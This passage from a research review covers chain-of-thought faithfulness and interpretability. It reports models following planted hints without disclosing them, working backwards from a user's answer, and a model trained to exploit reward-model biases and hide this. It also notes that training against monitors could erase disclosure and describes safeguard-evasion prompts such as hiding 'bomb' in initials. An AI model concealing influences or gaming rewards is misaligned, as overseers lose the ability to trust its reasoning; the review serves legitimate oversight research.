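With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained very little of the difference. These rates look much higher than Anthropic's, but they do not show that models have improved, because DeepSeek-R1 itself scored 74.8% in this experiment and 39% in Anthropic's. Young suggests that the hints in this experiment were more explicit, that its definition of acknowledgement was broader, and that the model may have changed since Anthropic's test.

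The two figures for the professor hint show how much the result depends on how acknowledgement is defined. If a model writes "the professor believes it's C, but I'll work it out myself" and then argues for C, the phrase search counts this as an acknowledgement, but a judge who asks whether the answer depended on the professor may not.

Some of the switches may also be accidental. The sixth hint, which only moved the target answer to the top of the list, produced 186 switches in 5,976 runs, or about 3%. If ordinary variation produces as many switches under every hint, nearly 30% of the consistency cases had nothing to do with the hint, and it did not belong in the reasoning. The acknowledgement rate for the rest would be about 50% instead of 35.5%. *From Plausible to Actionable*, a 2026 position paper, argues that tests of faithfulness should allow for models giving different answers and explanations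 to identical inputs.

Many users see only a model's final answer, which reveals much less than its reasoning about what influenced it. In a companion paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young searched the reasoning and the answer separately for keywords that mention the hint. In 55.4% of the cases where a model followed a hint, only the reasoning mentioned it. Both mentioned it in 32.4% of cases and neither in 11.8%. None of the 819 answers from GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, mentioned the hint, although 93% of its reasoning traces did. The prompt asked the models only to select an option, so a short answer that omits the hint is not necessarily an attempt to hide it.

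In *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026) tested eleven models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They used only questions that the model could usually answer, and planted a wrong answer as a hint in tags around each one. They measured the share of questions where the model followed the hint without mentioning it, minus the share where it chose the same wrong answer without a hint. The difference ranged from 3 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B to 38 for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 was only moderately likely to follow hints, but when it did, it was the most likely of the models to leave the hint unmentioned.

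They also tested one model, OLMo-3, after three stages of its training. After the stage that taught it to imitate example answers, it followed 19% of the hints and didn't disclose this in 43% of those cases. Its reasoning often expressed confusion, as in "I'll go with B, but I'm not sure why". After the next stage, which trained it on preferences between answers, it followed 15% and didn't disclose 57% of those, and it tended to invent an argument for the hinted answer. After the last stage, it followed 10% and didn't disclose 51% of those. The model therefore followed a hint without disclosing it in roughly 8%, 9% and 5% of all cases at the three stages. Undisclosed influence was rarer by the end of training, but the model was slightly less likely to disclose the hints it did follow than after the first stage.

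### Omission and unfaithfulness

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) argues that the hint test mistakes incomplete reasoning for unfaithful reasoning. No short text could record everything that happens inside a network, so a chain of thought may leave out the hint and still accurately describe other steps that mattered.

One study first reproduced the usual result on three small models, which left the hint out of their stated reasoning in at least 80% of cases. It then replaced the reasoning in these cases with three dots. In many settings, the answer changed in more than 20% of cases, and in up to 60%, which showed that the reasoning had contributed to it. For one of the models, a different test, which made the model unlearn single reasoning steps, found a step that mattered in at least half of the cases it could assess.

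They also sampled the reasoning repeatedly. If n samples switch to the hinted answer and c of them mention the hint, the chance that at least one of k samples mentions it is

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For the professor hint, one model reached nearly 90% at k = 16, while the other two stayed below 50%. More samples made little difference for hints in metadata or in visual marks.

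This is good evidence that a model can sometimes report an influence that it usually leaves out. It is less reassuring for a critic who has only one answer to judge, because any rate above zero produces a high score with enough samples. A model that mentions the hint in one sample out of eight would score about 88% with 16 samples, but a critic reading a single run would still miss the hint seven times out of eight. Incomplete reasoning can also lead the critic to approve the wrong thing. If a loan officer's model relies on an applicant's postcode, an accurate account of the applicant's income would not reveal this.

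A critic could sample many runs and look for reasons that appear in only a few of them. This takes more compute but requires no access to the model's internals. According to these results, the method would work better for a professor's opinion than for a tag in the metadata.

### Tasks that are too hard to do silently

The main objection to the hint experiment is that a model can follow these hints with almost no reasoning, just by copying a letter, whereas a harmful plan with many steps might be impossible to carry out without writing some of it down. Emmons and colleagues (2025) therefore distinguish reasoning that rationalises an answer the model has already reached from reasoning that computes the answer. They gave Gemini models hints that had to be worked out. The models followed these hints only slightly more often than chance, and often showed their working when they did.

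Dhoot and colleagues repeated this with their eleven models. One of their hints is (X + D) mod 4, meaning the remainder when X + D is divided by 4, with the letters numbered from A = 0. X is 23 and D is 3, so the sum is 26 and the remainder is 2, which points to option C. For most models, the rate of following such hints without showing the working fell close to the level expected with no hint. GPT-5.5's rate fell from 38 points above that level to 5 points above. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed many of the hard hints, but almost always did so openly. Qwen3.5-122B remained 17 points above, although it received a different type of puzzle from the others.

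The result supports the reply, but the explanation for it is less certain. A model might ignore a hard hint because it can't decode the hint without writing out the steps, or because reasoning about a planted answer makes the model less likely to use it, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two. The judge also applied different standards for openness. For easy hints, it checked whether the reasoning relied on the planted answer, but for hard hints it checked whether the reasoning carried out the calculation. A model that decoded a hard hint and then invented another argument for C would therefore count as open.

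Dhoot and colleagues also measured how much models needed to write out their reasoning. For each of five types of puzzle, they compared accuracy with a chain of thought to accuracy when the model had to answer immediately. Models hid their working no more often on puzzles they could solve without writing, which suggests that necessity isn't what makes them show it. The rate at which models followed a hint without mentioning it stayed at or below 30% for every combination of model and puzzle type. Models seem to show their working partly out of habit, and Dhoot and colleagues warn that training a model against a monitor could remove the habit.

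Models also vary a lot in what they can do without writing out their reasoning. On puzzles that involved multiplying large numbers, a chain of thought raised GPT-5.5's accuracy by 44–56 points, but Opus 4.8's by at most 12. These puzzles are easier than they look because they ask only for a remainder. To find (381 × 350) mod 4, one can multiply the remainders of 381 and 350, which are 1 and 2. A model that has learned this shortcut needs very little computation, so a critic cannot tell from how hard a task looks whether the model had to write out its reasoning.

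OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra in September, reports that reading this model's reasoning detects misbehaviour less reliably than it did with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Predicting answers to altered inputs

Hint tests show whether a model's stated reasoning mentions one known influence. Counterfactual simulatability is a broader test that measures whether reading the model's explanation helps someone predict how the model will answer altered inputs.

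Suppose a model answers that a 45-year-old man with chest pain does not have heart disease. Someone reads its explanation and predicts what it would answer if the man were 65. If the explanation is "his tests are mostly normal", the reader will probably expect the same answer. If it is "his symptoms would be worrying in an older man", the reader will expect a different one. The researchers then ask the model about the 65-year-old to check the prediction.

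A reader can often guess the answer without an explanation, so Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measure the improvement as a share of the largest improvement possible:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If readers predict 80 out of 100 answers correctly without explanations and 86 with them, the explanations reduce their mistakes from 20 to 14, a normalised gain of 6 / 20 = 30%.

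Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, on 7,000 pairs of questions about topics such as health, income and moral dilemmas. The two questions in a pair differed in at most two features, and both usually came from real data, which avoided strange combinations of features. Five other language models acted as the reader. Explanations raised the readers' accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, a normalised gain of 11% to 36.5%. The researchers reached the same conclusion when they used chains of thought instead of the explanations that users see.

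So a model's explanations carry information about how it will behave in similar cases, but even the best left about two thirds of the readers' mistakes uncorrected. Between 5% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, were so misleading that all five readers got the answer wrong. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight, explaining that it would "follow the principle of not taking active measures". When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, again killing the men. A critic who approved of the stated principle would therefore have approved a decision that apparently depended on the victims' sex.

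The researchers took a single answer to each question, so I would want repeated runs before concluding much from this one example. Across the study, changes to sex, race or age in the income questions did not make explanations more misleading than usual, but changes to education and occupation did. The models seem to have more trouble describing how they weigh the main factors than reporting the influence of socially sensitive ones.

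The test covers more behaviour than the hint experiment, but only on questions similar to the original. An explanation can also score well without describing how the model reasoned, as with the game-playing agents' explanations that were trained for predictability.

### Behaviour that the reasoning does not reach

An influence that a model never mentions can still shape its written reasoning. The 2025 paper *Thought Branches* suggests, for example, that a hint might produce one plainly illogical step, or a slight bias that builds up over many steps. A critic has a fair chance of spotting the illogical step. With a gradual bias, each sentence might look reasonable, and the problem would appear only when someone compared many runs with and without the hint.

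Stated reasoning also leaves out the computation within a single step, before the model writes the next token. Opus 4.8's remainders are a harmless example. New designs could involve more such computation. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes concern about looped transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly before writing anything. Several safety experts feared that other companies would take the technique further, until people could no longer follow a model's reasoning steps at all, though they did not claim that it necessarily made Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor. The argument from hard tasks would then apply to fewer and fewer tasks.

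Habits are a third gap, because a model may have no way of knowing that it has them. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) found in *Would this change your answer?* that Gemma-3-27B misread a short program whose function took parameters called "max" and "min". In 26 of 30 responses, it claimed that the function returned numbers from 2 to 9, when the correct range was 2 to 11. When the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b", it made the mistake once in 30. The model had evidently relied on the range the names suggested instead of the arithmetic. Another model replaced a user's data with a sine wave when converting code to the MATLAB programming language, apparently because it had a strong habit of plotting sine waves in MATLAB.

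Researchers can find such habits without relying on the model's own account of them. Karvonen and colleagues used a language model to spot odd behaviour, suggest causes, edit the prompt and count how often the behaviour returned. A full investigation cost about $1–2. It can establish that an edit changes the behaviour, but the researchers caution that the written explanations of why are often partly wrong.

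### Training models to explain themselves

If a model's explanations are inaccurate by default, developers can try to train it to give better ones, but correct explanations to train on are hard to find. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) used feature attribution to pick out an important word in each input, then trained models to name that word. Faithfulness improved on all three classification tasks, with signs of improvement on unfamiliar tasks and in longer explanations. But the training also teaches a model to repeat any errors in the attributions, including those that misled REVEALE's critic.

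Admoni compares the features that influenced a model's decision with those that its explanation emphasised. How closely they matched was only weakly related to the model's accuracy, so a more capable model does not necessarily explain itself better. Training the model to prefer explanations with a closer match improved its explanations without making its decisions worse.

Other researchers train on questions with hints, where they know what changed the answer, but large gains on these questions may not carry over to others. Karvonen and colleagues report that a method by Hase and Potts gained 35 percentage points on questions with hints but only 2 on more general ones.

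Karvonen and colleagues tried broader training data. They used thousands of edits from their investigations to train two models to answer yes or no when asked whether a given edit would change their own behaviour. "Yes" was correct if the edit changed the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and "no" if it changed it by 15 or less. Both models became substantially better at this, including on conversations from a different source and on hints, which had not been part of the training. They roughly matched Claude Opus 4.8, which had read the same conversations without special training.

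Training the models to write full explanations worked less well. The larger model improved from 59% to 68% at recognising when a hint had caused its answer, but the smaller one did not improve. For other behaviour, the explanations helped weaker readers predict what the model would do, but misled stronger readers with confident, specific claims that were often wrong. This is a serious drawback, because it is still unclear how a critic would learn of a cause that nobody had thought to ask about.

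Researchers disagree about whether a model has any special insight into itself. Mayne and colleagues found that a model's own explanations helped readers more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) also reports that models explained themselves better than other models trained to explain them did. But when Karvonen and colleagues trained two models on the same data about the first, the second predicted the first model's behaviour just as well as the first did.

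The studies may disagree partly because they made different comparisons. In Mayne and colleagues' study, the other models had no training on the model they were explaining, so that model's advantage in explaining itself could have come from familiarity with its own usual behavior. Familiarity would not account for the advantage in the 2025 paper, where the other models did have such training. According to Karvonen and colleagues, whose own task was similar, that paper found the advantage even when models had to predict whether removing a hint would change an answer.

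*Introspective Coupling* (2026) points out that nobody yet knows whether trained self-explanations would stay faithful if a model learned to deceive. If an outside model can learn to predict that model's behaviour as well as its self-explanations do, a critic who suspects deception can use the outside model's predictions instead.

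## Tracing the internal computation behind one answer

A critic who doubts a model's stated reasoning can compare it with the computation that produced the answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model released in October 2024, to find the cosine of 23,423 and multiply it by 5. The user in the prompt claimed to have worked out the final answer by hand and got 4. The model can't compute that cosine directly, but it wrote that the cosine was 0.8. The researchers traced the 0.8 to the user's 4 and the coming multiplication by 5, so the model had worked backwards from the user's answer. When they changed that answer, the model's reasoning consistently ended at the new one.

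An attribution graph is a diagram of which internal features influenced which others as a model produced one output. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method.

### Building a readable copy

Most language models are transformers, which alternate between two kinds of layer. Attention layers move information between positions in the text, and multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) process the information at each position. The neurons in an MLP are hard to interpret because a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so one neuron may respond to many unrelated things.

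Ameisen and colleagues therefore train a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the MLPs. It consists of features, which are meant to be more readable than neurons. Each feature reads the model's activations at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs at that layer and every later one. Training minimises

Σ ‖ŷ − y‖² + λ Σ tanh(c · ‖W‖ · a)

The first sum runs over layers and measures how far the imitated MLP output ŷ is from the real output y. The second runs over features and penalises active ones, so the transcoder learns to use only a few at a time. Here a is a feature's activation, ‖W‖ is the size of what it writes to later layers, and the constants λ and c set the strength and shape of the penalty. Researchers then label a feature by reading text that activates it.

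The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token. Its normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%. For an 18-layer research model, a transcoder with 10 million features had an error of 11.5%.

When the transcoder replaces the MLPs completely, its errors accumulate from layer to layer. In this test, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original 18-layer model's for 50% of prompts. The researchers excluded tokens that the original model predicted wrongly or with at least 80% confidence, so the figure would probably be higher on ordinary text.

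### Drawing and pruning a graph

To study a single prompt, the researchers add the transcoder's errors back in as fixed terms. They also fix the attention patterns (how much each position draws on each earlier one) at the values the original model used. These changes guarantee that the replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, so the matching output is not evidence that the two models work the same way.

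With these parts fixed, the influence of feature s on a later feature t is a simple product:

influence of s on t = activation of s × weight from s to t

The sum of all the influences on t, including those from error terms and the words of the prompt, determines whether t activates.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of these connections. To find the important ones, the researchers convert each node's inputs into shares that add up to 1, ignoring plus and minus signs, and put them in a matrix A. They then add up the influence along paths of every length:

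B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

By default, they keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the connections responsible for about 98% of the influence that remains. This leaves roughly one node in ten and one connection in 500. There may still be hundreds of nodes, so a person groups similar features by hand and draws a simpler diagram.

Two scores measure how much of a graph depends on error terms, which nobody can interpret. Suppose the output gets 60% of its input from one feature and 40% from an error term, and the feature gets 90% of its own input from the prompt and 10% from another error term. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that traces all the way back to the prompt, which is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. The completeness score is the average share of each node's input that doesn't come from error terms, weighted by the node's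 influence on the output, which is (1 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.9) / (1 + 0.6) = 0.71.

In one example from the 18-layer model, completeness was 0.80 and the replacement score was 0.61, which means almost two fifths of the influence began in error terms. Pruning the graph leaves more unexplained. For a prompt about an acronym, completeness was 0.87 in a graph with 236 nodes and 0.70 in one with 55.

Errors are also more common on some prompts than on others. When a user disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling and capitals, Haiku refused, but almost every node on the scrambled words was an error term, so the researchers could not trace what had triggered the refusal. Critics who study attempts to get around a model's safeguards will often have to deal with unusual text like this.

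### How a familiar name leads to an invented answer

Lindsey and colleagues used these graphs to study why Haiku sometimes admits it doesn't know an answer and sometimes makes one up. When they asked which sport Michael Batkin (a name they had invented) plays, Haiku apologised and said it couldn't find a record of him. When they asked about Michael Jordan, it answered "Basketball".

In the Batkin graph, the apology comes from a group of "can't answer" features. Features that respond to almost any conversation between a user and an assistant activate this group, so declining appears to be the default. "Unknown name" features activate it further. In the Jordan graph, features for Michael Jordan activate "known answer" features, which suppress both the "can't answer" and "unknown name" features.

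Suppose, using invented numbers, that a "can't answer" feature activates when its total input is above 0, and that the conversation itself contributes +4. Batkin's unfamiliar name adds 2, bringing the total to 6, so the feature activates and the model declines to answer. Jordan's familiar name subtracts 6, bringing the total to −2, so the feature stays inactive and the model answers.

The researchers tested this account by turning groups of features up or down in Haiku itself. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* gives the resulting probabilities:

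| Question about | Change to the model | Most likely first words |
|---|---|---|
| Batkin | None | Start of a refusal 99.7% |
| Batkin | "Known answer" turned up (+5×) | Chess 51%, tennis 14%, start of a refusal 9% |
| Jordan | None | Basketball 99.9% |
| Jordan | "Can't answer" turned up (+20×) | Start of a refusal 54%, basketball 34% |
| Jordan | "Unknown name" turned up (+20×) | Basketball 99% |

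They then looked at a natural mistake. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named a famous one that he did not write. Several of the "known answer" features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. In the invented numbers, they might contribute −5, which still leaves the total below 0. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, Haiku declined to name a paper. Apparently, a familiar name was enough to activate the features, even without a correct answer.

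A critic could use this evidence to reject the claim that Haiku names a paper only when it knows who wrote it, and could also accept that recognising the name helped to produce this mistake. Researchers could follow up on the graph with an easy behavioural test, asking for obscure facts about famous and unknown people and checking whether Haiku invents more answers about the famous ones.

The last row of the table is a reason not to accept much more. If unfamiliar names cause refusals through the "unknown name" features, turning those features up should have made Haiku more likely to refuse the question about Jordan, but it didn't. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. They also note that they had to change features by large multiples to get interesting effects.

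### When a graph finds nothing

Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose the published cases from these successes, and even there the graphs captured only a small part of the computation.

This matters most to a critic who looks for a harmful mechanism and doesn't find one. Suppose the critic initially thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has such a mechanism, and the method would reveal it a quarter of the time if it were there. After an unsuccessful search, that probability falls to (0.2 × 0.75) / (0.2 × 0.75 + 0.8), or about 16%. Lindsey and colleagues likewise conclude that failing to find a problem using these methods would add very little to a formal argument that a model is safe.

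### Where attention looks, and why

Because the method fixes the attention patterns, a graph can show what information moved between positions but not why it moved. In one example, Haiku had to choose the year World War II ended from 1776, 1945 and 1865, and it chose option B, 1945. The graph linked the letter B in the question to the letter B in the answer but did not show how the model recognised 1945 as correct. In the cosine example, the graph also did not show why the model attended to the user's answer.

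Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to cover this. An attention layer contains many heads, and each head gives a score to every pair of positions, one that is looking for information and one that may supply it. If we write the activations at the two positions as sums of features, the score splits into a sum over pairs of features:

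score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ bⱼ (vᵢᵀ W uⱼ) + error and bias terms

Here aᵢ and bⱼ are the activations of features at the two positions, vᵢ and uⱼ are their directions, and W is a matrix belonging to the head. With 100 active features at each position, there are 10,000 pairs, so researchers rank them by size and examine the largest. They also calculate how much each head contributed to each connection in the graph.

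For the question about the war, Kamath and colleagues found attention heads that tend to attend to correct answers, and do so more strongly when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer. These heads attended to option B because of a "correct answer" feature on its text. The researchers weakened this feature on option B and added it to the other options, and report that these experiments confirmed the mechanism.

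In another example, Haiku has read about "Aunt Sally" and must complete a later "Aunt". When the researchers removed features for the name of an aunt or uncle from the relevant attention heads' input at the word "Sally", the model suggested generic aunts' names instead. This required intervening on 3–10% of all heads. When they fixed the attention patterns of the remaining heads, fewer than half as many were enough, probably because other heads normally compensate. The original experiments kept all attention patterns fixed, so they could not have detected this kind of compensation.

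The method explains the score a head gives to a position, but the attention that position receives also depends on the scores of the other positions. If three positions score 4, 2 and 2, the first gets e⁴ / (e⁴ + 2e²), or 79%, of the attention. If the other two rise to 4, its share falls to 33%, although its own score and the explanation of that score are unchanged. Researchers can look up the competing scores but have to search them by hand.

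The new graphs also have a drawback. To keep the number of attention paths manageable, Kamath and colleagues replaced the transcoders with sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite the activations at each layer as a sum of a few features. With this change, influence through the MLPs is no longer a simple product, so the connections may depend more on the particular prompt.

More recently, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce the number of pairs. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, they split the space in which a head compares positions into a few readable components. A head gives a high score when features at the two positions line up within one component. A critic would have far fewer components to read than pairs of features. The researchers checked the method in a simplified setting before applying it to large language models.

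### Features that stay off

A standard graph contains only active features, so it can miss a feature whose inactivity explains the answer. In the Jordan example, the important feature is "can't answer", which stays off or nearly off. The researchers knew to look for it because they had already seen it in the Batkin graph.

Safety questions are often about why a model did not do something. One prompt hid the word "bomb" in the initials of other words, and Haiku began to give instructions before it stopped and refused. The graphs explained the words it wrote but not why it refused so late. Lindsey and colleagues searched by hand and found two features related to refusals or harmful requests that were only weakly active when the model wrote "bomb". They suspected that the model had not yet connected the word with the request to make one. When they activated a feature for making a bomb at that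 point, the model could refuse immediately.

Comparing pairs of similar prompts, as in the Batkin and Jordan case, is still the main way to find such features. It works if the critic can think of a suitable second prompt. Ameisen and colleagues suggest searching more systematically by switching off each active feature in turn and recording which inactive ones become active.

### From one prompt to many

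A graph describes the model's computation on one prompt, and Ameisen and colleagues compare it to approximating a curve near one point. Its error terms and attention patterns come from that prompt. On another prompt, the model may use different features or combine the same ones differently.

Haiku may even use several methods at once. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it activates features for Texas, which lead to Austin. When the researchers replaced these with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". But the graph also has a direct connection from Dallas to Austin that bypasses Texas. So "Haiku works out the state first" is an incomplete explanation of this answer, and it could be wrong for a city where the direct connection is stronger.

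Repeating the exercise on more prompts is hard because the same behaviour may involve different features each time. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them.

Long texts are also harder to trace. Each graph explains one token, so fully explaining a 500-token answer would require 500 graphs, and each graph grows with the text before it. For longer prompts, the researchers can follow only the most influential nodes and count the rest as error, which keeps the graph readable but leaves more of it unexplained. The agent runs discussed earlier are much longer than any of the published examples.

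Averaging over many graphs can widen the scope. Lindsey and colleagues made graphs for 200 harmful requests and found several dozen features that consistently mattered when Haiku refused. The features fell into several loose groups, which suggests that refusal doesn't depend on a single internal switch. This supports a claim about refusals of that kind, but it is weaker evidence about harmful requests that the model grants.

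A simpler check is to count how often one feature is active. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model that other researchers had trained to exploit known biases in the program that scored its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. One feature representing these biases was active in all 100 short conversations they tried, but in only one of the 100 when they presented the same text without the conversation format. These counts are a good reason to reject the claim that the model considers these biases only when they are relevant.

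Grouping features by hand also limits how many prompts anyone can study. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes a program that varies the concepts in a prompt, records how each feature responds, and groups features that behave alike. A summary of the work, *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, reports average scores of 0.53 for replacement and 0.83 for completeness on two graphs about capital cities. Two graphs on a common textbook example are weak evidence that the method works generally. Swapping the places named in the prompt suggested that early and late layers differ in what carries over to new cases.

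Ameisen and colleagues also tried to read connections that hold for every prompt, using the transcoder's weights. Most of these weights turned out to be hard to interpret. With millions of features sharing the same space, two features can have a large weight between them although they are never active together. To filter out such accidents, the researchers multiplied each weight V by how strongly the two features tend to be active together:

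adjusted weight = V × E[a_s a_t] / E[a_t]

Many more of the strongest connections then made sense. But if one feature always silences another, the two are never active together, so the adjusted weight between them is 0. The filter would therefore remove a connection like the one between "known answer" and "can't answer" if the first always silenced the second.

The researchers got their best result across prompts from arithmetic. There are only 10,000 ways to add two numbers from 0 to 99, so they could chart exactly when each feature is active. Haiku combines several rough methods. To add 36 and 59, it uses some features to estimate the size of the sum and others to calculate the final digit, 5, from 6 and 9. Suppressing the feature for numbers ending in 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as though the model had added 9 and 9 as the final digits. By the same logic, suppressing the feature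 for numbers ending in 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91.

The complete charts also revealed mistakes in the labels. The researchers had relied on example texts alone and labeled a feature for "6 plus 9" as "the sum ends in 5". For a subject like refusals, nobody can list every possible input to catch such mistakes.

### Explanations drawn from the weights

A transcoder is a separate network, so there is always a question of whether it works like the original. Weight decomposition avoids this by dividing the original network's own weights into parts that add up to the whole:

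W = P₁ + P₂ + … + Pₙ

The aim is to find parts of the model so that each input needs only a few of them. If one part stores facts about athletes and another stores capital cities, deleting the second should not affect the answer about Michael Jordan, and a critic can test this directly. The parts may also cover more behaviour than a graph does, because they belong to the model rather than to one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues mention early work of this kind as one of several approaches that have had initial success, but only in settings much smaller than a model like Haiku.

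Another option is to train a network that is easier to read by forcing most of its weights to be zero. If every neuron has 1,000 inputs, a billion paths lead back through three layers. With ten inputs each, there are only 1,000 paths, and a person or program could plausibly check them all. However, the sparse network is less capable, and explanations of it can't validate an ordinary model unless someone shows that the ordinary model solves the task in the same way.

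### Whether there is one correct explanation

Critics of this research argue that many different graphs could explain the same answer equally well. For example, if pedestrians and dogs always appear together in the self-driving car's training data, a transcoder could represent them with two features or with a single "pedestrian with dog" feature. Both options reproduce the network's activations on that data, but the penalty on active features favours the single feature. A graph built with that feature would show no separate response to dogs, whether or not the network has one.

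Real transcoders can also produce different graphs for the same prompt. On "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", transcoders trained separately for each layer produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features, while the cross-layer transcoder reduced that chain to features in the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but in the longer one, Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the shorter graph is unfaithful if this also happens in the original model.

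They also measured faithfulness more generally, by making the same change in the original 18-layer model and in its replacement. One layer later, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, and the differences grew considerably with each layer after that. Larger transcoders, which are better at predicting the model's next token, did slightly worse on this test, so copying a model's outputs more closely apparently doesn't guarantee copying how it produces them.

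Older kinds of circuit have a similar problem. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, describes work in which Marks and colleagues kept a small set of features and replaced the rest with their average values. The circuits they interpreted had a faithfulness of 0.21, where 1 means that the circuit alone does as well as the full model. Ameisen and colleagues cite Miller and colleagues, who report that such scores can change a lot with seemingly minor choices about how to remove the other parts.

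The best evidence on the other side comes from changing the original model. Replacing the Texas features with California ones made it answer "Sacramento", which would be unlikely if those features had nothing to do with the answer. Across 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of switching the first feature off. Different methods can also agree. Nikankin and colleagues had already found, by studying individual neurons, that language models add numbers by combining rough rules, much as the transcoder features do.

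These experiments are only partly independent of the graphs. The researchers change features up to a chosen layer and hold the MLP outputs there fixed, so a feature's direct effects within that range match the graph automatically. They also usually pick the range of layers that produces the largest effect. Only the indirect effects and the final answer really test the graph, so the model answering "Sacramento" is more convincing than a change in a neighbouring feature.

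A critic may not need a unique explanation. If two graphs use different features but both predict that replacing Texas will change the capital, either is good enough to test that claim. The disagreement matters when their predictions differ, as they might for a dog without a pedestrian, and then the critic has to run the experiment. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* describes a study by Hanna and Ameisen (2026) that sets its standard of proof in advance. A model counts as planning a rhyme only if it represents the rhyming word before writing it and that representation affects what it writes.

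Outsiders can now run such comparisons. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced software for making these graphs on open-weight models. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the graphs, hosts replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations. Someone still has to train a transcoder for each model, which Ameisen and colleagues estimate takes about 210 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip, for a model with 2 billion parameters, and about 3,844 hours for one with 9 billion. Training a second transcoder to see whether its graphs agree with the first would roughly double the computing time.

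## Translating a language model's internal states into text

Attribution graphs take a lot of work to read. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) instead describes a model's activations in English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues developed the method at Anthropic and used it to help audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026).

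### Training by reconstruction

An NLA consists of two language models, both adapted from the model under study. The verbalizer receives one activation, in the place where a word would normally go, and writes four or five short passages about it. The reconstructor reads only this text and tries to rebuild the activation. Training minimises the average of

‖h − ĥ(z)‖²

where h is the activation, z is the text and ĥ(z) is the reconstructor's attempt. The researchers scale every activation to length 1 beforehand. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement, which makes it more likely to write the kinds of text that led to small errors.

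This objective doesn't require readable English. When the researchers started from plain copies of the target model, the verbalizer wrote nonsense, and some early runs degenerated into garbled text even as reconstruction improved. They now begin by giving snippets of text to Claude Opus 4.5 and asking what a language model would be thinking about at the end of each one. They first train both halves of the NLA on these answers, paired with the target model's real activations. The verbalizer therefore learns its style from guesses by Opus, which was given the text but not the activations. A penalty during later training keeps the verbalizer's wording close to that style.

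The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

1 − (average error of the reconstructions / average error of always guessing the mean activation)

If guessing the mean gives an error of 0.5 and the NLA gives 0.15, the score is 0.7. NLAs typically score 0.3–0.4 after the first stage of training, and the finished ones for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 scored 0.6–0.8.

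### True and false statements in the same text

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model ended the second line with "rabbit". The NLA's text for the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit, which suggests that the model had planned the rhyme. To test this, the researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the text, along with related words, and rebuilt an activation from each version. They added the difference between the two to the model's activation. When the added difference was large enough, Opus 4.6 stopped writing "rabbit" and tended to end the line with "mouse" or "house", although the change worked properly only about half the time.

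The same NLA text also quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket, painting in the summer", which is not in the prompt. The reconstructor can rebuild the activation from the rest of the text. If the reconstruction ĥ(z) is the same with and without a false sentence, its error is also the same, so training to reduce that error does not discourage the sentence.

A false statement may even improve the reconstruction. One NLA text about a passage on Korean historical records named a source that the passage didn't mention. If the activation represents the subject but not the exact source, naming a wrong source from the right dynasty could bring the reconstruction closer to the activation than naming none. Consistent with this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting false statements related to the passage hurt reconstruction more than deleting unrelated false ones. Deleting true statements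 hurt it even more, but the differences were too noisy to check individual statements.

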